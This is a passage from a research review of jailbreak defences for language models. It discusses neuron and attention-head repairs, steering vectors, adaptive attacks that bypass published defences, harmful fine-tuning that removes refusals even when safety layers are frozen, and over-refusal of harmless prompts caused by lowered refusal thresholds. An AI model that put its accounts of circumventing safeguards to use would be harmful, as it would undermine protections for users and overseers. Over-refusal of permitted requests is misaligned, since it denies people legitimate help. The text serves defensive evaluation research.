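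LED's place in the table needs a qualification because the method uses jailbreak prompts to choose its target layers. Zhao and colleagues write that it requires no adversarial samples, which is true of its training pairs but not of this step. If those prompts came from the same attacks as the test prompts, the tested attack types influenced the choice of layers, even though they were absent from the training pairs.

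*NeuronGuard*, by Gao, Quan and colleagues, later used LED as a baseline on three models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Its five prompt attacks included TAP and Puzzler, which Zhao and colleagues had not tried in their original evaluation of LED. LED cut the average success rate from 25% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 33% to 14% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 22% to 6% on Falcon3-7B. The protection carried over to new attacks and new models, though less completely than the original results suggested. It also varied by attack and model. LED removed 86% of GCG's successes but only 40% of TAP's on Llama, while on Falcon it did better against TAP than against GCG.

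Circuit-guided scaling also depends on attack data, though less visibly. For each model, Chu and colleagues used results under GCG and ADV-LLM to choose which combination of components to scale. In Llama-3-8B, scaling both kinds of head gave a safety rate of 89% under ADV-LLM. Scaling the safety neurons as well cut it to 27% and made the model less safe on plain requests. On the other five models, the same addition raised the safety rate under ADV-LLM. Someone who applies the method to a new model therefore needs one set of attacks for choosing the settings and a different set for testing the result.

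A repair procedure can also generalise across attacks even if no individual repair does. *ASGuard* (2025) describes a defence that finds attention heads vulnerable to a particular attack, rescales their activations and then fine-tunes the model. Its first target was a jailbreak that rewrites requests in the past tense. When applied to GCG suffixes and to requests rewritten in logical form, the same procedure found a separate list of vulnerable heads for each attack. The procedure is useful to a defender who already knows which attack to expect. Showing that a repair transfers would require repairing the heads found for one attack and testing the model on the others.

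### Why a repair might transfer

Different jailbreaks appear to change a model's internal state in partly similar ways. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each jailbreak type $j$, they ran the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference between the two states:

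$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h(x \text{ with jailbreak } j) - h(x)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of requests, and $h$ is the state in a middle layer at the end of the instruction. For each model, they then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each of 12 to 14 types and subtracted one type's vector from the model's states while it answered.

Subtracting one jailbreak type's vector usually stopped the other types too. Depending on the vector and the model, the average success rate fell from 100% to between zero and 14%, compared with between 57% and 71% for a random vector of the same length. The vector from GCG's unreadable suffixes stopped every jailbreak in all three models for which it was computed. Adding that vector to plain harmful requests made Vicuna-13B comply 79% of the time, compared with 3% for a random vector.

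A possible explanation is that many jailbreaks weaken the model's signal that a request is harmful. But the types that weakened it most were not the most successful, and Ball and colleagues caution that the evidence is correlational.

The transfer of these vectors is encouraging for a repair, but it may occur simply because subtracting any of them works much like adding the refusal direction, which makes a model refuse almost anything. Each vector points from the state of a request the model tends to refuse towards the state of one it answers. The transfer experiments subtract the vectors only on jailbreaks, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the model would refuse under the same treatment. The experiments also change the model's whole state at every token, while a repair to a few heads or neurons can reach only part of what the jailbreaks have in common. NeuroBreak's experts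 found that template attacks share a failure pathway that rewritten requests seem to avoid.

Circuit-guided scaling was as uneven on Mistral-7B as on Qwen2.5-7B, raising the safety rate from 3% to 70% under AutoDAN but only from 2% to 34% under PAIR.

### Adaptive evaluation

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of them.

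Nasr and colleagues take their standard from computer security, where evaluators assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. Some attackers have the weights and can compute gradients, some see the probabilities of the model's words, and some see only its text. In every case the attack is a loop that proposes prompts, scores the model's responses and uses the scores to improve the next prompts. The prompts can come from gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search or people. For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants.

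Chu and colleagues describe their tests with regenerated GCG suffixes, PAIR and AutoDAN as adaptive, but the tests don't meet this standard. Gan and colleagues' attack on their own JailNeuron detector comes closer because they designed the attack around the detector.

A successful adaptive attack shows that a defence is not robust, but a failed one doesn't show that the defence is robust, because the attack may have been weak. Researchers who test their own repair also have little incentive to make the attack succeed. Reporting how much computation the attack used, and whether it also broke the unrepaired model, would help readers judge how strong the attack was.

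Circuit breakers, SN-Tune's main rival and one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, performed very differently in two studies. In the SN-Tune study, attacks on a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers succeeded only 3% of the time on average. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, which used another set of GCG prompts, the model's safety rate was 84% without circuit breakers and 65% with them. A low attack success rate in one paper is therefore poor evidence of how well the same defence will work on another paper's prompts, even when the attack hasn't been adapted to the defence.

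### Over-refusal as a moved threshold

A repair can lower the attack success rate either by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or by making it refuse on weaker evidence of harm.

Suppose a model gives every prompt a score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Within each kind of prompt, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 1 for jailbreaks, 0 for harmless prompts that look harmful, and −3 for mathematics questions. The table compares a repair that lowers the threshold with one that raises the average score of jailbreaks to 2.5.

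| Model | Threshold | Jailbreaks answered | Harmless lookalikes refused | Mathematics refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before repair | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | below 0.001% |
| lower threshold | 0 | 16% | 50% | 0.1% |
| better discrimination | 1.5 | 16% | 7% | below 0.001% |

Both repairs cut the attack success rate from 69% to 16%. But with the lower threshold, the model refuses half of the harmless lookalikes, because it is no better at distinguishing them from jailbreaks than before. Adding the same amount to every prompt's refusal signal has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

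Some methods treat the threshold openly as a setting. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tunes two copies of a model, one to refuse harmful prompts and one to comply with them, and changes less than 5% of the parameters in each. The difference between the copies is a set of weight changes $\Delta\theta$, and the repaired model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\Delta\theta.$$

For each category of harm, the method tries values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 3 and looks for the one that produces the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless prompts below 10%. The limit is 15% for health and legal topics, where harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart. A different limit would give a different attack success rate with the same $\Delta\theta$, so when two repairs are compared by attack success alone, the difference may only reflect their limits.

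Chu and colleagues argue that circuit-guided scaling sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests rather than simply causing more refusals. One can roughly check this from their figures by assuming, as in the example, that scores are bell-shaped with equal spread. On Mistral-7B, the safety rate under regenerated attacks rose from 36% to 62%. If a lower threshold alone had produced that gain, over-refusal would have risen from 31.6% to about 57%. It rose to 48.3%, which suggests that about two thirds of the gain came from a moved threshold. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation also gives about 57%, but over-refusal rose only to 28.0%, so most of that gain seems to come from better separation of harmful and harmless requests. The check is biased in the edit's favour, because the safety rate also counts garbled answers as safe.

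XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) is a test suite for exaggerated safety behaviour. Its harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to shoot a portrait. A model that reacts only to the word "shoot" will refuse to answer. NeuroBreak's expert used XSTest to find that the first version of the repair had caused over-refusal.

General ability benchmarks would probably have missed this. Most of their questions are like the mathematics questions in the example, so far from the threshold that even a large shift causes few refusals. Many benchmarks also just compare the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers, so the model can't refuse. In Chu and colleagues' results, changes in accuracy didn't match changes in over-refusal. Llama-2-7B lost more accuracy than Mistral-7B but refused fewer harmless prompts than before, while Mistral-7B refused far more.

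Open-ended tests let the model refuse, but few of their prompts look harmful. Besides MT-Bench, Zhao and colleagues tested LED on Just-Eval, where a judge rates qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. The average score fell from 3.44 to 3.28 on Mistral-7B and stayed at 3.17 on Llama-2-7B. A model could start refusing many borderline requests without lowering its average if the test contains hardly any such requests.

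Even XSTest can miss over-refusal triggered by a prompt's template. A repair might teach the model to refuse anything in a role-play template. The model would then do well on template jailbreaks and on XSTest, whose questions have no template, but it would refuse a novelist who uses such a template to get help with a character. Testing harmless requests in the same templates as the harmful ones would reveal this.

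### What small samples can show

Many of these evaluations use about 100 prompts per attack. If none of $n$ independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate can still be as high as

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. For 100 attacks the limit is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

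Even a 1% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

This assumes that every attempt on a request has the same chance of success. A measured rate of 1% could also mean that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, in which case repeating a failed request would never work. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by trying each request many times and reporting its success rate separately.

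Repeating a test with the same prompts provides less information than the number of answers suggests. Chu and colleagues ran 100 GCG prompts through each edited model with five random seeds, and the edited Qwen3-4B gave no unsafe answers. If these were 500 independent attacks, that result would suggest a true rate below 0.6%. Yet suffixes regenerated against the edited model succeeded 11% of the time. The five runs measured how much the results vary with the seed, but they did not test prompts outside the set.

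Small samples also limit comparisons between defences. On 100 GCG prompts, Chu and colleagues found safety rates of 100% for latent adversarial training and 99% for circuit-guided scaling on Llama-3-8B, a difference of one answer. Ball and colleagues' transfer tests used only 20 examples for each pairing of a vector with a jailbreak type, so even if a pairing had no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The evidence for transfer rests mainly on the averages over all jailbreak types, which are more reliable.

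### From research models to released ones

Most of the repairs' results come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, though Steer2Edit tested a model as large as Llama-2-70B. Many of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and Qwen3, from 2025, is among the newest. A repair made on one model can't simply be copied to another, because a particular attention head, such as head 12 in layer 16, has no fixed counterpart in other models. The procedure for finding components and choosing the strength of the edit can transfer, but someone has to run it again for each model.

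Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, point out that newer models refuse harmful requests much more reliably than the models researchers used to develop many attacks and defences. They argue that evaluators should measure what a defence adds to the protection a model already has. Under AutoDAN, for example, Llama-3-8B had a safety rate of 99% both before and after circuit-guided scaling, so the edit contributed nothing to that figure.

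Models that refuse plain requests more strongly still need defences against jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues ran nine jailbreaks on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that good behaviour on plain requests did not imply resistance to jailbreaks. They tested defences that operate while a model runs, rather than edits to its components. How much these defences helped depended heavily on the model and the attack, and some caused substantial over-refusal.

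They also found failures that a judge of the final answer would miss. When a model works as an agent, planning steps and using tools, a defence can make its final message safe but leave its plans, stored memory or tool use unsafe. Tests of component repairs have mostly judged chat answers. A repair that strengthens refusal at the start of an answer may not affect a harmful action the model takes before answering.

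Some of the repairs would be practical to release. Circuit-guided scaling doesn't slow the model down, and NeuronGuard fits into the last stage a developer controls before publishing the weights. NeuronGuard can't help someone who has access to a model only through an online service, though. Neither paper reports that a developer has adopted its method. The experiments used edited copies of models that companies such as Meta and Alibaba had already released. A developer could make a similar edit without announcing it, so we can't tell from the papers whether any released model contains one.

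## When a repair moves the failure elsewhere

Many repairs rest on the assumption that the place where researchers find a behaviour is also the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on facts instead of refusals. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, and located each one with a method called causal tracing. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject ("Space Needle") so that the model lost the answer ("Seattle"), then restored the original states in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect of those layers is the share of the lost probability that returns:

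$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

They then rewrote each fact with ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Localisation was a poor guide to editing, because edits generally did not work better in layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

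ROME rarely failed, which may exaggerate the result. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If refusal works the same way, a successful edit to a located component doesn't show that the location mattered. This explanation fits the experiments in which random neurons achieved much of the benefit of selected safety neurons.

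Removing a component can also change what the others do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less.

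Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, a later one adds 0.5 and a feed-forward block subtracts 1.0, for a total of 1.5. With the first layer removed, the later one adds 1.5 and the block subtracts only 0.6. The total falls by 0.6, to 0.9, so the first layer's contribution appears to be 0.6 instead of 2.0. DeepMind observed this kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, so compensation doesn't require dropout. The compensation was only partial, and the experiments did not cover refusal.

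### Three kinds of shift

After a repair, an attack can still succeed through different layers, heads or neurons. Researchers can detect this only by repeating the localisation on the repaired model. Gu and colleagues did so after training six models against noise. The most fragile layer changed in all six, although the new one failed less often than the old one had. Distributed Safety Alignment deliberately moves refusal to new neurons, so movement isn't always a fault.

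The failure can also shift to another type of attack. An attacker who can choose will use whatever works best, so the highest success rate matters more than the average. For example, the activation boundary defence sharply cut the average success rate of six attacks on Vicuna-7B, but AutoDAN still succeeded 79.2% of the time. A repair can also make another attack more effective, as ordinary refusal training did with PAIR on Llama-3-8B.

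Finally, harmful answers can give way to refusals of harmless requests, as happens when a repair only lowers the model's threshold for refusing.

### Safety layers and how to freeze them

The clearest test of whether a located region can be defended comes from work on fine-tuning, which can remove a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, look for a block of consecutive middle layers that distinguish malicious questions from ordinary ones, and call them safety layers. (Zhao and colleagues used the same name for the early layers that LED edits.)

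They begin by comparing the model's states at the last token of the prompt. With $n$ and $n'$ as ordinary questions and $m$ as a malicious one, the gap at layer $\ell$ is

$$g_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\angle(h_\ell(n), h_\ell(m))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\angle(h_\ell(n), h_\ell(n'))\big],$$

where $\angle$ is the angle between two states. The gap is close to zero in the first layers, widens quickly in the middle and then levels off. The layers where it widens are the initial estimate.

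Li, Yao and colleagues then use a scaling test to find the exact limits of the safety layers. They multiply the weights of a candidate block of layers by a constant and count how many of 731 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refuses, repeating the test as they extend the block one layer at a time. If the constant is above 1, the count should rise while each added layer is a safety layer and fall once the block includes unrelated layers, so the peak marks the last safety layer. In seminar slides that share the paper's title, Baek lists the resulting blocks as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

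The defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), keeps the weights of these layers fixed while the rest of the model trains. Li, Yao and colleagues report that it preserves much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new task.

Li, Su and colleagues tried to reproduce the localisation. The angle comparison gave the same pattern with ten different sets of harmful questions, but they could not reproduce the scaling test's result. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used a GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with a human annotator. On two other sets of harmless questions, the refusal count for Llama-2-7B had several peaks between layers 16 and 29, whereas the published block ends at layer 14. The place where malicious and ordinary states begin to diverge is therefore repeatable, but the exact block to freeze depends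 on the data.

### Harmful fine-tuning around the frozen layers

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether freezing a located region stops an attacker who knows which layers are frozen. They fine-tuned six models from four families on small sets of harmful examples. After 100 examples, the unprotected models refused at most 6% of harmful requests.

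The attacked models still represented harmful prompts differently from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the attacked ones. The probes scored between 0.75 and 0.995 at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence that safety training survived the attack, because new probes trained on three base models, which never had safety training, scored between 0.91 and 0.94.

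To find where refusal broke down, they ran the original and attacked models on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's whole state with the original's, and repeated this at every step of the answer. The layers above kept their attacked weights. The recovery depth is

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{last}}\},$$

where $R(\ell)$ is the refusal rate after a patch at layer $\ell$ and $R_{\text{last}}$ the rate after a patch at the last layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, a patch at layer 12 restored refusal to at most 5%, and a patch at layer 15 restored it to between 77% and 91%. So the attacked weights above layer 12 could still undo refusal when they received a normal state, but those above layer 15 mostly could not. The depth was the same in all three runs. In a control, Lee and colleagues inserted states from a harmless prompt, which restored refusal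 to at most 10%, so the recovery wasn't just a reaction to unfamiliar input.

They then froze every layer up to roughly the recovery depth and repeated the attack. The table gives the percentages of refusals and unsafe answers with 100 harmful examples, with ranges covering three runs. Refusals are counted by matching stock phrases in fluent text, while Llama-Guard separately classifies answers as unsafe.

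| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, frozen | Unsafe after attack, unfrozen | Unsafe after attack, frozen | Recovery depth, unfrozen and frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 15, 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 15, 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 15–18, 18 |
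| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 19, 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 31, 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 36–40, 43 |

By the phrase-based measure, freezing preserved almost no refusal in any model. Freezing the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for SPPFT did little better. On the four models for which they reported these layers, refusal fell from at least 93% before the attack to between 0% and 19% after it. Freezing the same number of consecutive layers elsewhere in the model preserved about as much refusal.

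Lee and colleagues write that the original evaluation of SPPFT used only backdoor or ordinary instruction data. Baek's slides also list an attack with harmful data and report much lower harmful rates with SPPFT than with full fine-tuning. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the paper, since the abstract of an earlier one, *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), mentions only backdoor and normal data.

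The change in recovery depth needs careful reading. If the frozen layers are identical to the original ones, a patch there can't change anything, so the recovery depth has to lie above them. What freezing doesn't determine is how far above. On Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues moved the boundary in steps:

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| none | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
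| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | at least 30 in every run |

Freezing the first six layers left the recovery depth at 15. Once the frozen region covered layer 15, the depth jumped to about ten layers above the boundary. In the reverse patch, Lee and colleagues inserted the attacked model's late states into the original model, and refusal fell to 0%. States from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 70% to 85%. Together, these results are good evidence that the failure moved in Llama. The evidence from the other five models is weaker because Lee and colleagues measured the depth with only one boundary for each. In OLMo-2-7B, one of the unfrozen runs already had a recovery depth of 18, so the failure may hardly have moved.

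### Where freezing helped

Freezing worked much better when the attack used fewer harmful examples. The table shows refusal rates in per cent after these smaller attacks. The last column is a control in which Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Other end frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
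| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

On Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, refusal stayed close to its original level, and which layers were frozen clearly mattered. On Yi-1.5-9B, freezing either end worked, so that result isn't evidence for freezing the located layers in particular. OLMo-2-13B is missing because the small attacks didn't succeed on it even without freezing.

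A company that offers fine-tuning could realistically receive a customer's dataset that contains a few harmful examples by accident. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests with freezing, compared with 0% to 10% without it. The model with freezing also still learned the customer's task. With 15 harmful examples, its refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%. Freezing therefore protects against a few accidental harmful examples, but not against a customer who decides how many to include.

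A company could also remove such examples before training. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes how to find the layer whose scaling most affects refusal and use its states to rank training data by risk. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on the 1,000 examples that layer 13 ranked highest did more damage than fine-tuning on those ranked highest by any other layer, which suggests that layer 13 identifies risky data well. A layer used this way has to rank data accurately, but it doesn't have to withstand an attack on its own weights.

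The 100-example results also look better when judged by Llama-Guard's ratings. The rate of unsafe answers was lower with freezing in all six models, most clearly in OLMo-2-13B. Freezing the other end had little effect on this rate, except in Qwen2.5-14B. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama-Guard rated safe even though they contained no stock refusal rose from 7% without freezing to 30% with it. Nearly all of these answers were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. In one, the model repeated a request about stealing company data and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical". Such an answer declines the request in substance, so freezing failed less completely than the near-zero refusal rates suggest.

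Two models also resisted when the attacker could train only the last layer. OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73% of requests and OLMo-2-13B refused 90% to 96%, while the other four models refused at most 13%. Freezing all but one layer would also limit what a legitimate customer could teach the model.

Other attempts to protect safety components during fine-tuning have also had mixed results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues preserved some refusal by keeping safety neurons separate from those that general text depends on, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing the top safety weights hardly helped. Both groups fine-tuned on harmless data, so the number of harmful examples can't explain the disagreement. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other neurons may compensate when a safety region is frozen. However, the kind of compensation that McGrath and colleagues found happens without any training, while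 the attacks on frozen layers succeeded by training the layers that weren't frozen.

### Five checks for a localisation

Lee and colleagues also tested repairs that a defender makes after the attack. One of them removes the two strongest directions from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. Against the basic attack, it restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models, with no increase in over-refusal. They use its later failures, together with the results on freezing, to propose five checks for any defence based on a localisation:

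1. **Tell the attacker about the defence.** Against attackers who knew the defence, refusal on Llama-3.1-8B was close to 0% with freezing and exactly 0% after the removal of the two directions.
2. **Report the range in which the defence works.** Freezing held on Llama-3.1-8B with five harmful examples and failed well before 100. Removing the two directions gave an average refusal rate of 85% after the shortest fine-tuning run and 34% after the longest, even though those attackers weren't trying to evade it.
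3. **Test harmless prompts.** Adding the refusal direction back to an attacked Qwen model raised refusal of harmful requests to 98%, almost the original 99%. But the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original had refused none.
4. **Compare the repair with a matched control.** Another repair kept only the part of the weight change that lay along directions linked to safety training. Against the two adaptive attacks, it restored refusal to between 92% and 98%, but so did shrinking the whole change to the same size. Against ordinary attacks it did better than shrinking, so the chosen directions mattered only there.
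5. **Give the defender a way to notice failure.** A detector based on the shape of the weight change caught only 3 of 14 cases in which removing the two directions had failed. Lee and colleagues had set its threshold to flag about 5% of harmless fine-tunes.

The main experiments on SN-Tune, SafeTuning and circuit-guided scaling lack the fourth check. For jailbreaks, the range in the second check would cover the number of attempts or the amount of optimisation an attacker can use, instead of the number of harmful training examples. A defence that fails a check can still be useful. Freezing, for example, still helps against accidental contamination.

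The experiments behind these checks were narrow. Every attack used the same kind of training and harmful examples from one dataset, and most tests of post-attack repairs used only Llama-3.1-8B.

### From fine-tuning attacks to prompts

An attacker who fine-tunes a model can change any layer that isn't frozen. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, the first 18 layers worked exactly as before, but the later layers learned to comply. An attacker who only writes prompts can't change any weights, and the prompt has to pass through the repaired layers before it can affect the later ones.

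This could make a repair more durable against prompts than freezing was against fine-tuning. If the repaired layers produced the same states for a jailbreak as for a refused request, later layers with unchanged weights would respond with a refusal. But a repair tested on known prompts may not produce those states for new ones, and the later layers may already contain other ways to comply. The relocation study casts doubt on the idea that refusal can fail only in the located region, but it doesn't show that a prompt can exploit other regions.

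Lee and colleagues have only one result on jailbreak prompts. After they removed the two strongest directions from attacked models, refusal held up in 12 of 13 tests with jailbreak templates that the original model also refused. None of those prompts targeted the repaired model, so the result is weak evidence about whether the repair moved the failure elsewhere.

A direct test would adapt their method to prompts:

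1. Collect successful jailbreaks of several types, and pair each with a plain version of the request that the model refuses.
2. Run the jailbreak, but replace its states at one layer with those from the refused version, only at the tokens that end every prompt. Find the shallowest layer at which the model refuses again.
3. Repair the layers around that depth in one copy of the model. In another copy, make an equally large change to other layers.
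4. Generate new attacks against both copies and the original model with the same computing budget, and measure the recovery depth again for the attacks that succeed.

The restriction in step 2 is necessary because both runs use the same weights. If researchers replaced the states at every token, the model would refuse no matter which layer they chose.

Suppose the recovery depth is 14 before researchers repair layers 12 to 16. If new attacks succeed as often as before and the depth moves to 24, the failure has moved, as long as the depth stays near 14 in the original model and the control copy. If the attacks succeed but the depth remains at 14, they have overcome the repair at the repaired layers. If they rarely succeed even with a much larger budget, the repair holds against that type of attack. Running the other attack types on the repaired copy, along with harmless requests in the same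 templates, would reveal the other two kinds of shift.

If a repair worked well, few new attacks would succeed, so it would be hard to measure whether the failure had moved to other layers. With only five successful attacks, a change in depth could easily be chance, so researchers would have to keep generating attacks until they had enough successes to compare.
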